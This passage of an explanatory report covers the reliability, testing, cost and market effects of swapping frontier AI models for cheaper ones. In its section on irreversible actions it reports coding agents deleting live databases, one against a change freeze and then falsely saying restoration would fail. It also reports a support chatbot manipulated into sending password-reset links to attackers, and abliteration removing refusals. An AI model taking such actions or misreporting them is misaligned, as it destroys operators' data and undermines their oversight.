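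Reliability has improved more slowly than capability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer-service and general-assistant tasks, running each task five times. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, resistance to faults and rewording, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Over 24 months, the score rose moderately on customer-service tasks and barely rose on general-assistant tasks. Recent models broke fewer rules and predicted their own success more accurately, but their consistency improved little. The most common violations in customer service were wrong charges and refunds.

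They also found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, which seems to conflict with Qwen's poor result. The way they measured consistency may partly explain the conflict. Their score for each task is $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that fails every time gets the maximum score. A buyer needs pass^k, which gives that agent zero.

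The study covers two benchmarks with one harness each, and it predates GPT-6 Astra. But newer models have not closed the gap. On the game-programming tasks in *OpenGameEval* (2026), published in October, the success rate was about 31 points lower when a task had to be completed in all five attempts rather than in at least one.

### When an AI judge does the grading

Many companies have an AI model grade what code can't, such as whether a reply was misleading. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave such a judge the full transcripts and the source code of the grading program. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program found. When it was also given the server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The company should therefore use code to grade any rule that code can check.

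A judge's misses also raise the upper limit on the failure rate that a test can support. If a judge with that miss rate reports no failures in 300 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.8%, compared with 1% if the judge missed nothing.

Sometimes the judge flags a problem but nothing happens. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an ordering agent built for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 defects in them. Across 220 conversations, the judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the software that decided whether a conversation passed did not use those notes. The test conversations included unusually many difficult cases, so ordinary traffic would probably contain fewer defects. Any company can check for ignored warnings by feeding in a known failure and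 seeing whether an alarm goes off.

A company that knows its judge's error rates can correct for them. If the judge flags a share $r$ of runs, catches a share $s$ of real failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of good runs, the true failure rate is

$$\frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose the judge flags 2% of runs and catches 60% of failures. The true failure rate is about 1.7% if the false-alarm rate $f$ is 1%, but only about 0.2% if $f$ is 1.9%. Few companies could measure $f$ precisely enough to tell these cases apart, and if the judge flags nothing, the formula can't reveal any failures. When failures are rare, people should review every flagged run and a random sample of the others.

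*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) offers a practical way to measure a judge, which is to add known errors to correct runs. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs of tasks with medical records, 137 by AI agents and 56 scripted, and made 416 copies, each with one error, such as the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory check. Six open-weight models then judged the originals and the copies. When the models saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell the faulty copies from the originals. When they also saw the agent's actions and the records system's responses, they flagged only 7% of the correct runs and detected most of the errors.

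Together, the judges and a rule-based checker caught 97% of the errors. They would probably catch a smaller share of real mistakes, because the checker's rules covered much the same errors that Ghafouri inserted. The airline could run the same kind of test by taking 100 correct refund chats and changing the amount in some and the booking number in others. If its judge flags the altered chats hardly more often than the originals, the airline should not rely on it.

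### Launching in stages

A company can begin by running the new configuration on live requests without letting it act. The harness records what the agent would have done, and staff compare this with what the existing system did. This uses extra tokens but puts no customer at risk. It can't show how customers would respond to the new agent, so the company can next let the agent handle a small share of real traffic, beginning with actions that are easy to reverse.

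A first month without failures is weak evidence that the system is reliable. If the airline moves 1% of its 100,000 monthly tasks to the cheaper model and the true failure rate is 0.1%, it should expect one failure that month on average, with a 37% chance of none. As the share grows, live traffic supplies the thousands of varied trials that the test set lacked. But the statistical limits hold only if the company notices failures, and a customer who receives a refund by mistake may not complain, so staff should audit a random sample of completed tasks.

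The airline should decide beforehand what would stop the rollout. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot. If the airline expects 0.1% of tasks to fail, it should expect five failures in the first 5,000. It might stop if it found more than ten, which would happen by chance in only about one in 70 launches if the true rate were 0.1%.

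### Which changes require a new test

A new model version requires the full test, even when it is an upgrade. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3%, while the older GPT-5.4 averaged 65.4%. A new harness version, a new tool or a different guard also requires the full test, because each can change what the agent can do. After a small change to the prompt, the company might rerun only the rule-breaking requests, the attacks and a sample of ordinary tasks. It should still run these tests, because Rabanser and colleagues found that many models are sensitive to mere rewording of their instructions.

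A model can change without warning. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name, and that resellers may serve versions compressed to different degrees under one name. Companies should request a fixed version where the provider offers one. They can also run the same 200 or so tasks every day, which would quickly reveal a fall in the completion rate from 90% to 80%, but not a rise in the rate of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%.

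Every failure found after launch should become a permanent test case. Several defects in Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent returned after the developers fixed them, and the automated check again failed to report them.

### Signs that a substitution is failing

Harmful failures are too rare to give early warning, so a company has to watch more common events. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agent drift" for an agent's gradual departure from its original behaviour. For the airline, the signs might include:

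- more retries, steps or tokens per completed task;
- more blocked actions, especially repeated attempts at the same one;
- more escalations to the stronger model or to staff;
- more cases in which employees override the agent's decision;
- more customers who contact the airline again about the same request.

Rising escalations also reduce the saving. In the earlier cascade from Sol to Astra, if the share of chats that escalate rose from 30% to 60%, the average cost would increase from 16.5 to 25.5 cents. Such a rise is easy to detect. If 30% of 1,000 daily chats normally escalate, chance alone will rarely move the figure by more than three points, so a day at 35% is worth investigating.

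The cause may be harmless, such as a storm that fills the queue with unusual requests. Running a sample of the same chats through the old configuration would help show whether the requests or the agent had changed.

If employees override the agent less often, the agent may have improved, or employees may have stopped reading what they approve. The airline can check whether employees are still reading requests by occasionally adding a deliberately incorrect refund request to the approval queue. If an employee approves it, the airline cancels the refund before any money moves.

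## Making the decision, with a worked example

A deployer who has counted the costs and measured the failures can compare the options with one rule. It first discards every option whose worst credible loss it could not accept. From the rest it chooses the one with the lowest

$$C + pL$$

where $C$ is the operating cost per task, including checks and a share of the engineering, $p$ is the residual failure rate and $L$ is the average loss per failure.

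In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) give a more general version, which is the value of the completed work minus the costs of running the system and the expected loss from each kind of failure. If all the options complete the same share of tasks, the value of the completed work is the same for each and cancels, leaving the formula above.

Abbas and colleagues leave some harms, such as a severe clinical error or the disclosure of sensitive personal data, out of the sum because nobody can price them defensibly. For each of these harms, the company sets a maximum probability and rejects any option that exceeds it, however much that option would save. Testing can't realistically confirm that a probability is below a very low maximum, such as one in a million, so for the most serious harms it is usually more practical to leave the dangerous tool out of the harness.

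### A refund agent with 100,000 tasks a month

Suppose a company needs an agent to handle 100,000 refund requests a month. It can use a cheaper model with heavy controls, a frontier model with light controls, or a frontier model with heavy controls, and all three options complete the same number of requests. All the figures are invented. The cheaper model costs $0.20 per task and the frontier model costs $1.10. Light controls add $0.05 per task. Heavy controls add $0.35, of which $0.15 is for checks and $0.20 covers a $20,000 monthly engineering bill.

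| Option | Operating cost | Failure rate | Total if a failure costs $100 | $250 | $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model, heavy controls | $0.55 | 0.5% | **$1.05** | $1.80 | $3.05 |
| Frontier model, light controls | $1.15 | 0.2% | $1.35 | **$1.65** | $2.15 |
| Frontier model, heavy controls | $1.45 | 0.1% | $1.55 | $1.70 | **$1.95** |

Two options cost the same when the average loss equals the difference in operating cost divided by the difference in failure rate. For the cheaper model and the frontier model with light controls, that is

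$$\frac{1.15-0.55}{0.005-0.002} = \$200.$$

The two frontier options break even at an average loss of $0.30 / 0.001 = \$300$. The cheaper model is therefore the best choice if the average loss is below $200, the frontier model with light controls is best between $200 and $300, and the frontier model with heavy controls is best above $300.

The airline's $340 fare falls just inside the last range, at $1.79 per task against $1.83 with light controls. If the airline could recover half the money it refunds by mistake, the average loss would fall to $170 and the cheaper model would be the better choice. A good process for reversing mistakes can therefore change which model a company should buy.

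The $200 threshold also assumes that both models complete the same share of tasks. If the cheaper model completed five fewer tasks in every 100 and a person charged $5 to finish each one, its average cost would rise by $0.25 per task and the threshold would fall to about $117.

### The same agent with 20,000 tasks

A smaller company with 20,000 tasks a month would pay the same $20,000 for the same controls, or $1.00 per task. The cheaper model would then cost $1.35 per task before any losses. The frontier model with light controls would still cost $1.15 and fail less often, so it is a better choice than the cheaper model whatever a failure costs. Heavy controls on the frontier model would raise its cost to $2.25 and would be worth buying only if a failure cost more than $1,100.

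Ignoring its extra failures, the cheaper model must handle at least 25,000 tasks a month to match the frontier model's cost of $1.15 per task. If each failure costs $100, that minimum rises to 40,000.

### Why some researchers recommend the strongest model

In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) use a similar formula but reach a much less favourable conclusion about cheap models. They compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with cheaper models on hard mathematics questions. When waiting time was ignored, the reasoning models were more economical once the cost of a mistake passed a low threshold, which the paper gives as both $0.01 and $0.20. A single large model usually beat a cascade once a mistake cost more than $0.10. They advise companies that automate meaningful work to use the most powerful model available.

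The thresholds are so low because the cheaper models made far more mistakes. If an extra six cents per question prevents 30 errors in every 100, it pays for itself once an error costs 20 cents. In the refund example, an extra 60 cents per case prevents only three failures in every 1,000, so a failure has to cost $200 before the extra spending pays for itself. The advice is sound for hard questions on which models differ greatly, but it doesn't apply to work where the cheaper model is nearly as reliable, whether on its own or because of controls.

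One of their results shows that the pairing of models also matters. A cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B, a mediocre model by itself, outperformed the large model even when a mistake cost as much as $10,000, because Llama was unusually good at detecting its own wrong answers.

### What uncertain failure rates do to the thresholds

The $200 threshold depends on a difference of 0.3 percentage points, which few companies can measure well. The table varies only the cheaper model's failure rate.

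| Cheaper model's failure rate | It wins if a failure costs less than |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | $450 |
| 0.4% | $300 |
| 0.5% | $200 |
| 0.7% | $120 |
| 1.0% | $75 |

Suppose the company found ten failures in 2,000 test tasks. The estimated failure rate is 0.5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.24% to 0.92%, which puts the threshold between about $80 and $640. With 100 failures in 20,000 tasks, that range narrows to about $150 to $290.

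The company may not need that much precision. The cheaper model is the better choice throughout the wider range if a failure costs $40, and the worse one throughout if a failure costs $2,000. More testing is worth paying for when the likely loss falls inside the range. Zellinger and Thomson suggest working out the best option across a range of possible losses, since the same option is often best over much of it.

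A configuration chosen because it had the fewest test failures probably has a higher failure rate than its test showed. Suppose a company tests ten configurations on 2,000 tasks each, and all ten have a true failure rate of 0.5%, or about ten failures per test. There is an even chance that the best of them will show five failures or fewer. If the company then picks that one, it will probably see at least twice the failure rate it measured.

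Hu, Zhan and colleagues measured this effect with routers in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (2026), using recorded results from 19 task families. Each router had to keep its share of wrong answers below a ceiling and answer a minimum share of requests. They picked the cheapest router that met both limits on a test sample, then checked it on new requests. It broke a limit in 32% of the cases where they would have deployed it.

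Among the cheaper routers that passed, choosing the one with the most headroom cut this to 24%. Also requiring a margin of five percentage points cut it to 7%, and a ten-point margin cut it to under 2%. Safer routers cost more to run. Hu and colleagues' method, which also allows for statistical uncertainty, brought the figure below 1%, but its routers cost about 2.4 times as much on average, over a slightly different set of cases.

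Their ceilings were loose, allowing 30% to 70% wrong answers, so a company dealing with rare harms can't copy a five-point margin. It could require the upper end of the interval, rather than the estimate, to be below its limit. It should also retest the selected configuration on tasks that weren't used to select it.

### Losses that the deployer does not pay

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. Another page on the site contradicted this, and the airline refused the refund. Air Canada argued it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest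 and fees.

The airline paid only because Moffatt pursued the claim for more than a year. If Moffatt had given up, the mistake would have looked like ordinary revenue in the airline's accounts. Suppose one misled customer in ten gets a ruling like this one. The airline then loses about $81 per mistake on average, while customers lose about $651 each before any compensation. Using the refund agent's thresholds and ignoring the exchange rate, the airline would choose the cheaper model if it counted only its own loss, but the frontier model with heavy controls if it counted the customer's.

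Zellinger and Thomson's estimate for medical diagnosis has the same gap. They multiply an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to one, roughly 1 in 1,500, and get $333 per error. That may be a fair estimate of what a hospital pays, but it leaves out nearly everything patients lose, because most never sue.

Abbas and colleagues argue that $L$ should include the damage to everyone a failure affects, and that harm to people who never accepted the risk should normally have a limit on its probability instead of a price. When a payment only moves money between parties, they count the net damage it reflects instead of the amount paid. A wrongful refund loses the airline $340 and a wrongful refusal saves it $340, so an airline that counted only its own money would prefer an agent that refuses too often. When everyone's losses and gains are counted,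 the $340 cancels out, and the damage from either mistake is mainly the time and trouble of correcting it, plus whatever someone lost by relying on it.

The operator benefits from low estimates of $L$, and Abbas and colleagues want the figures published with reasons so that others can contest them. They also want the limits on severe harm to hold for each affected group, not just on average. Otherwise an agent could meet its overall limit while failing customers who write in a less common language.

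### Rare losses and losses that arrive together

An average can also hide a loss the company couldn't survive. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 failures cost the refund company $50 each and the other costs $100,000. The average is about $150, so by the formula the cheaper model is the better choice, saving $15,000 a month compared with the frontier model under light controls. But the cheaper model fails 500 times a month, so the company should expect a $100,000 loss about every two months, compared with every five months with the frontier model. A large company could absorb those losses, but a small one might reasonably pay the extra $15,000 a month to have them less often.

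The company may not know about the large losses when it decides. If it reviews 100 failures, there is a 90% chance that none of them caused a large loss, in which case it will conclude that a failure costs $50.

Attackers can also cause many failures at once. In spring 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to send a password-reset link to their own email address. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the AI tool worked as intended, but separate code had a bug and did not check whether the address belonged to the account. Accounts with two-factor authentication were protected.

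The attacks began around 17 April and lasted about six weeks. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. The number of victims may be lower, because some resets may have come from the accounts' owners. The hackers could read private messages and see dates of birth. According to SecurityWeek, they reportedly took and sold prominent accounts, including those of the Obama White House and Sephora, and some shared videos showing how the attack worked.

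A failure rate measured on ordinary requests in March probably would not have predicted this, because once the method spread, failures were no longer independent events with a small fixed probability. A stronger model might have identified the requests as suspicious, but a line of code comparing two email addresses would have stopped them whichever model was running. A limit on total refunds also helps against unforeseen attacks. The refund agent could stop and alert an employee whenever a day's refunds reach twice the usual amount, which would limit the worst credible loss to roughly one bad day's refunds.

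### Actions that cannot be undone

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes (Fortune, 2025). It then incorrectly reported that restoring the data would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually, so the incident did far less damage than the loss of months of work it could have caused. Replit later separated customers' development databases from their live ones and improved its tools for restoring data.

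A frontier model doesn't remove this danger. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that the hosting company, Railway, let a single command erase a storage volume without confirmation, and that the backups were on the same volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the founder spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. Under the decision rule, this was a frontier model with light controls, and its worst credible loss was the whole business.

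Permissions alone don't show which actions are dangerous in this way. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by whether a mistake can be reversed. Of the 481 tools they could compare, 118 had built-in labels that disagreed with this draft classification. In recorded runs, the researchers could trace 29 successful attacks to a relevant action. A guard based on the classes held up that action in all 29, while a simpler rule that only separated reading from writing caught 18. The guard added nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs.

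A company can make some actions reversible before the agent runs. *CoAgent* (2026) describes tools written in three parts. The first saves whatever an undo would need, such as a copy of a database, the second carries out the action, and the third can reverse it. Emails to outsiders and payments can't be reversed this way. The airline could still hold each refund for a day before paying it, so that an employee or an overnight check has time to cancel it.

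### When to replace, when to mix and when to keep the frontier model

Full replacement makes sense for a large volume of similar tasks where a mistake costs little and the company can notice and reverse it. Code should also be able to block or cap the few actions that could do serious damage. With refunds capped at $50, the cheaper model in the example would still be the better choice if its failure rate were 1%, twice the estimate. A company in that position can tolerate a fair amount of uncertainty about how often the model fails.

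A mixed system is better when the cost of a mistake varies greatly between tasks and the company can sort the tasks in advance. Suppose a failure costs $60 on 90% of the refund requests and $1,000 on the other 10%, with the failure rates unchanged. The average loss per failure is $154, so by the simple rule the cheaper model should handle everything, at $1.32 per task. If the frontier model with heavy controls takes the expensive 10%, the average cost per task falls to $1.01, saving $31,000 a month. The program that sorts the requests may only have to read the refund amount.

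Most of the routers and cascades described earlier send a task to the stronger model because it looks difficult. Abbas and colleagues add that a router should also consider how much harm a wrong answer would do. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) applies this to each step of an agent's work. A small local model proposes an action, and a separate program estimates the chance that it will fail. The harness uses that estimate, the riskiness of the action and the remaining budget to decide whether to run the action, check it further or pass the step to a stronger model in the cloud. A 5% chance of failure might be fine for a lookup but not for a payment. A system can also divide the work by type, with a cheaper model drafting the explanation of a refund and a separate check deciding whether to issue it.

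A company should keep the frontier model if it has too few tasks for the savings to cover the cost of the controls, as in the example with 20,000 tasks. It should also keep the frontier model if preventing serious harm depends on judgement that code can't check, such as noticing what a customer's file leaves out, and the frontier model is measurably better at it. The case for keeping it is stronger still when the harm would fall on people who can't easily claim compensation, or when the company can't run enough tests to show that the cheaper model stays within its limits.

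If the worst credible loss is unacceptable even with the frontier model, as it was at PocketOS, the company should block the agent from taking that action or have a person carry it out, rather than rely on a better model.

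## Effects on access and on the market for AI

When many deployers choose between cheaper and frontier models, their choices also affect who can afford capable AI and who profits from selling it.

### What buyers did in 2026

In July, O'Brien reported a Bain & Company consultant's estimate that token costs at the large companies Bain advises had been doubling almost every other month. At $200 per developer per month, a company with 20,000 developers pays $4 million a month. PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) attributes the rise in costs to agents, which use more computing than chatbots, and to the laboratories' switch from flat subscriptions to per-token pricing.

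A few companies replaced frontier models completely. Lindy, a startup that makes AI assistants for email and calendars, was spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll. In June it moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, which its founder called ten times cheaper, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. The head of another startup, Comment.io, told NPR that a cheaper model wasn't worth it if the team had to spend two or three more weeks fixing its mistakes. Both decisions could be right, because Comment.io is writing a new software product and would probably spend much more than Lindy to fix a failed task.

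Larger companies mostly built systems that mix open and closed models. *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (Tan, 2026) reported that open models handled 20% of AT&T's AI use in May and 40% by September, and that the company was saving up to 80% on AI costs. *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese article that draws on Financial Times reporting, says AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day and wants to raise the open share to 70% within a year. A router sends employee queries to a cheaper model when they are simple enough. In *The Tokenomics Equation* (Markus, 2026), AT&T's data chief describes the company's own router as "cache-aware". This matters because switching models partway through a conversation normally means paying full price for the new model to reread it.

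Quality fell by only 2% when AT&T sent queries to cheaper models, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source*. That figure is an average, so answers to some kinds of query may have become much worse, and it does not measure harm.

Uber spent its annual AI budget in about three months. It then cut its cost per request by 34% and per session by 52%, partly by using open-weight models. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that Uber's total AI cost has stayed flat since March despite much heavier use. Airbnb's customer-service agent combines 13 models, including Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Lowy Institute.

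### Surveys, tokens and payments

Estimates of how far companies have moved to open models range from 6% to 58%, mainly because they measure different things. Tan cites OpenRouter, a platform where users choose among many models. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, cites token traffic recorded by the data company Databricks. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports a survey of 400 US decision-makers for Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* uses payments that US businesses make through Ramp's cards and invoicing service.

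| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Open models' share of use by OpenRouter's US users | 10% (August 2025) | 58% (August 2026) |
| Open-weight share of companies' tokens, Databricks | 7.3% (July 2026) | 30.9% (November 2026) |
| Open models' share in Menlo's survey | 11% (2025) | 19% (September 2026) |
| AI-buying businesses that pay for a model-serving platform, Ramp | 4.5% (January 2026) | 6.4% (August 2026) |

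OpenRouter's figure is high partly because the platform attracts people who want to switch models. Ramp's is low partly because it counts businesses, so a company that processes billions of tokens counts the same as one that processes a few thousand. Ramp's figure is also only a proxy, because model-serving platforms sell closed models too, and a company that runs open models on rented cloud computers may not appear in it at all.

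Token counts make open models look more important than they are in money. Menlo puts the average price at $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. If 30.9% of a company's tokens went to open models at those prices, the open models would receive only

$$\frac{0.309 \times 0.13}{0.309 \times 0.13 + 0.691 \times 0.70} \approx 7.7\%$$

of what it spent on tokens. Companies could therefore move nearly a third of their tokens and still send over 90% of the money to closed laboratories. In Menlo's estimates, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google increased their combined share of companies' AI spending from 50% to 69% in a year, while open models were also gaining.

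Payments also show that most users of open models have added them to frontier models rather than switched. In June, 96.4% of the businesses that paid for model-serving platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). These businesses spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times the median among businesses that buy AI. The 96.4% figure doesn't rule out large cuts in spending on frontier models, because a company that reduced its Anthropic bill by 90% would still count as a customer.

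Much of the move to cheaper models was within the laboratories' own product ranges. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in September, but was still higher than at the start of July. Ramp found that the growth in volume came from cheaper models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series, and that some companies had made these the default for all employees.

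The backlash has slowed the growth of AI spending, but spending is still rising. Among the top 1% of spenders, spending per employee fell by 9.7% in August, though this may only reflect summer holidays. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that total AI spending reached a new peak in October, 1.65% above September.

### How substitution can widen access

Cheap models let organisations do some kinds of work they could not otherwise afford. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute compared the costs of Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. A security team with $1,000 could run 80 such tasks with Opus or about 3,600 with DeepSeek.

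Running an open-weight model locally helps organisations that can't send their data elsewhere. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) found that open-weight models were more popular in highly regulated industries than in business generally. One software executive also wanted to avoid depending on a laboratory that might launch a competing product.

Running a model locally isn't always cheap. A suitable computer costs about $30,000, according to an estimate in Fortune (2026). The same money would pay for 400,000 of the airline's refund chats on GPT-6.2 Sol, at 7.5 cents each. For a small company, the main reason to buy the computer is privacy.

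It also can't run the strongest open-weight models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Even at half a byte each, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. Most companies that want Kimi K3 will have to rent access to it.

Open-weight models also give deployers an alternative when laboratories hold back their best models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Existing models remain on sale, so agents that use them can keep running, but companies can't buy Anthropic's next improvement during the pause.

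Open-weight models can't fill that gap immediately because they trail the frontier. If the pause lasted longer than their lag, they could catch up with the models Anthropic still sells, provided they kept improving at the same rate without new frontier models to learn from. Whether they would is part of the dispute over distillation.

### How far open-weight models trail

Government testers estimate the lag by finding the closed model that performs most like a given open-weight one and comparing their release dates. The table gives estimates from CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and from AISI's tests of hacking ability.

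| Open-weight model | Tester and subject | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

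AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. The lag seems to have narrowed, though AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

Developers' own figures tend to make their models look closer to the frontier than outside tests do. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, but CAISI, which included private tests, found a gap of eight months.

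The gap also depends heavily on the task. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. A company that uses AI to check calculations may lose nothing by switching to GLM-5.2, while one that uses it for long programming jobs could lose nearly half of its successful jobs.

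Kimi K3, released in July, showed a similar contrast. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on the text leaderboard of the evaluation site Arena and cost 40% less. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a joint test by the British and American institutes in which the model had to attack a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

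These estimates predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. In the newer *ShellBench* results, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed little more than half as many attempts as Astra, so the newest open-weight models still trail on work that many companies would want to hand over to AI. A six-month lag may also matter more than it used to. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi put Kimi K3 about six months behind and wrote that the months are "denser now".

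### Why the poorest deployers may gain least

A cheap model needs external controls to be safe, and those controls cost a small company almost as much as a large one. In the refund example with 20,000 tasks a month, a company that dropped the controls would cut the cheaper model's operating cost by 85%. The company would see the saving on its next invoice, but the harm might appear months later or fall on customers who never complain.

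Nobody seems to have measured how many small companies give in to this temptation, but the evidence on who uses open models suggests that know-how is scarce. Ramp's model-serving customers are among the heaviest spenders on AI. In Menlo's survey, only 10% of AI developers had trained a model further for their own purposes, and 91% of those relied on outside partners. A firm with five employees can't have its own staff build routers and retrain models, as AT&T can.

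Some of the best controls cost little. A cap on refunds takes a few lines of code, and most harnesses let the user block a tool. A small company will find it much harder to pay for the thousands of trials needed to measure a rare failure, so it should choose work in which failures do little harm and are easy to reverse.

A deployer's own controls also can't stop other people from misusing a model whose weights are public. The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, ban those who misuse it and withdraw the model. AISI points out that developers permanently lose these options when they publish the weights. Anyone who downloads the model can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests, or edit the weights to remove its refusals, a technique known as abliteration.

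Someone who removes the safeguards from their own copy of a model can endanger other people, but does not make an airline's unmodified copy less safe. In the joint test, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and it completed the whole simulated intrusion in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate path for the attacker, so a well-defended company would be much harder to break into. Still, releasing a capable model lets criminals as well as small businesses run it as an agent, and because the lag behind the best closed models is short, defenders have only a few months to use those models to prepare.

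### Who gains market power

Frontier laboratories have so far kept most of the money, partly because they offer cheaper tiers themselves. GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on everyday tasks at about a sixth of the cost, so customers can save money without leaving OpenAI. As a result, OpenAI loses less business to rivals but earns less from each task.

Ramp's figures show how much volume the laboratories need in return. The average price that businesses pay per million tokens fell by 41% between March and September, from $1.15 to $0.68. To earn the same revenue, the laboratories would have to sell

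$$\frac{1}{1-0.41} \approx 1.69$$

times as many tokens, or 69% more. Part of the fall comes from buyers choosing cheaper models rather than from price cuts, but the effect on revenue is the same.

Economic research suggests that lower prices increase AI use just enough to raise total spending. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated a short-run price elasticity slightly above one, so a 1% price cut raises the number of tokens sold by slightly more than 1%. With an elasticity of 1.1, a 41% price cut would raise spending by about 5%. Over longer periods, new uses such as agents could increase demand by much more than this estimate implies.

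OpenAI and Anthropic get about 80% of their revenue from businesses from the top 1% of spenders, according to Fortune (2026). Those buyers are the best able to build routers and run open models, which gives them bargaining power that a small company lacks.

#### Bundles and switching costs

OpenAI and Anthropic sell harnesses as well as models. The head of Comment.io told NPR that the two companies' monthly subscriptions include tokens at a huge discount, which he doesn't expect to last. While the discount lasts, a frontier model in its maker's own harness can cost less than an open-weight model with a lower list price. A company comparing the two should also calculate the cost at full token prices, since it may be paying those prices a year later.

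The maker of a popular harness can also raise rivals' costs unintentionally. Anthropic did this when a Claude Code update disrupted caching for imec's open-weight models, a problem it had little commercial reason to test for.

Switching between coding tools is easy, and Ramp's economist calls the cost minimal in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. By February 2026, 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the share a year earlier (Kharazian, 2026). Okta (2026) also found that fewer companies had a single AI provider.

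Switching an agent that issues refunds to a new model is much harder than switching a programmer's subscription, because the company must fully retest the agent, which can take thousands of trials. The companies that test most carefully therefore face the highest switching costs.

These costs may help explain why closed models received about 80% of tokens in earlier OpenRouter data, although they cost six times as much as open models on average (Nagle and Yue, 2025, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*). Some users kept paying for closed models even when an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. OpenRouter's US users have since moved most of their use to open models, so whatever kept them on closed models was not permanent.

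#### Guards, harnesses and computing

Open-source software makes it hard for sellers of guards and harnesses to charge much for the basic product. AT&T's routers for employees, for example, used LiteLLM, which anyone can download. Vendors can still charge for work specific to each company, such as writing its refund rules or testing whether a guard catches its agent's mistakes. If the rules exist only inside a vendor's product, the customer will find it harder to leave. Rules written as ordinary code, which the deployer owns and runs before each tool call, work with any model and make the next switch cheaper.

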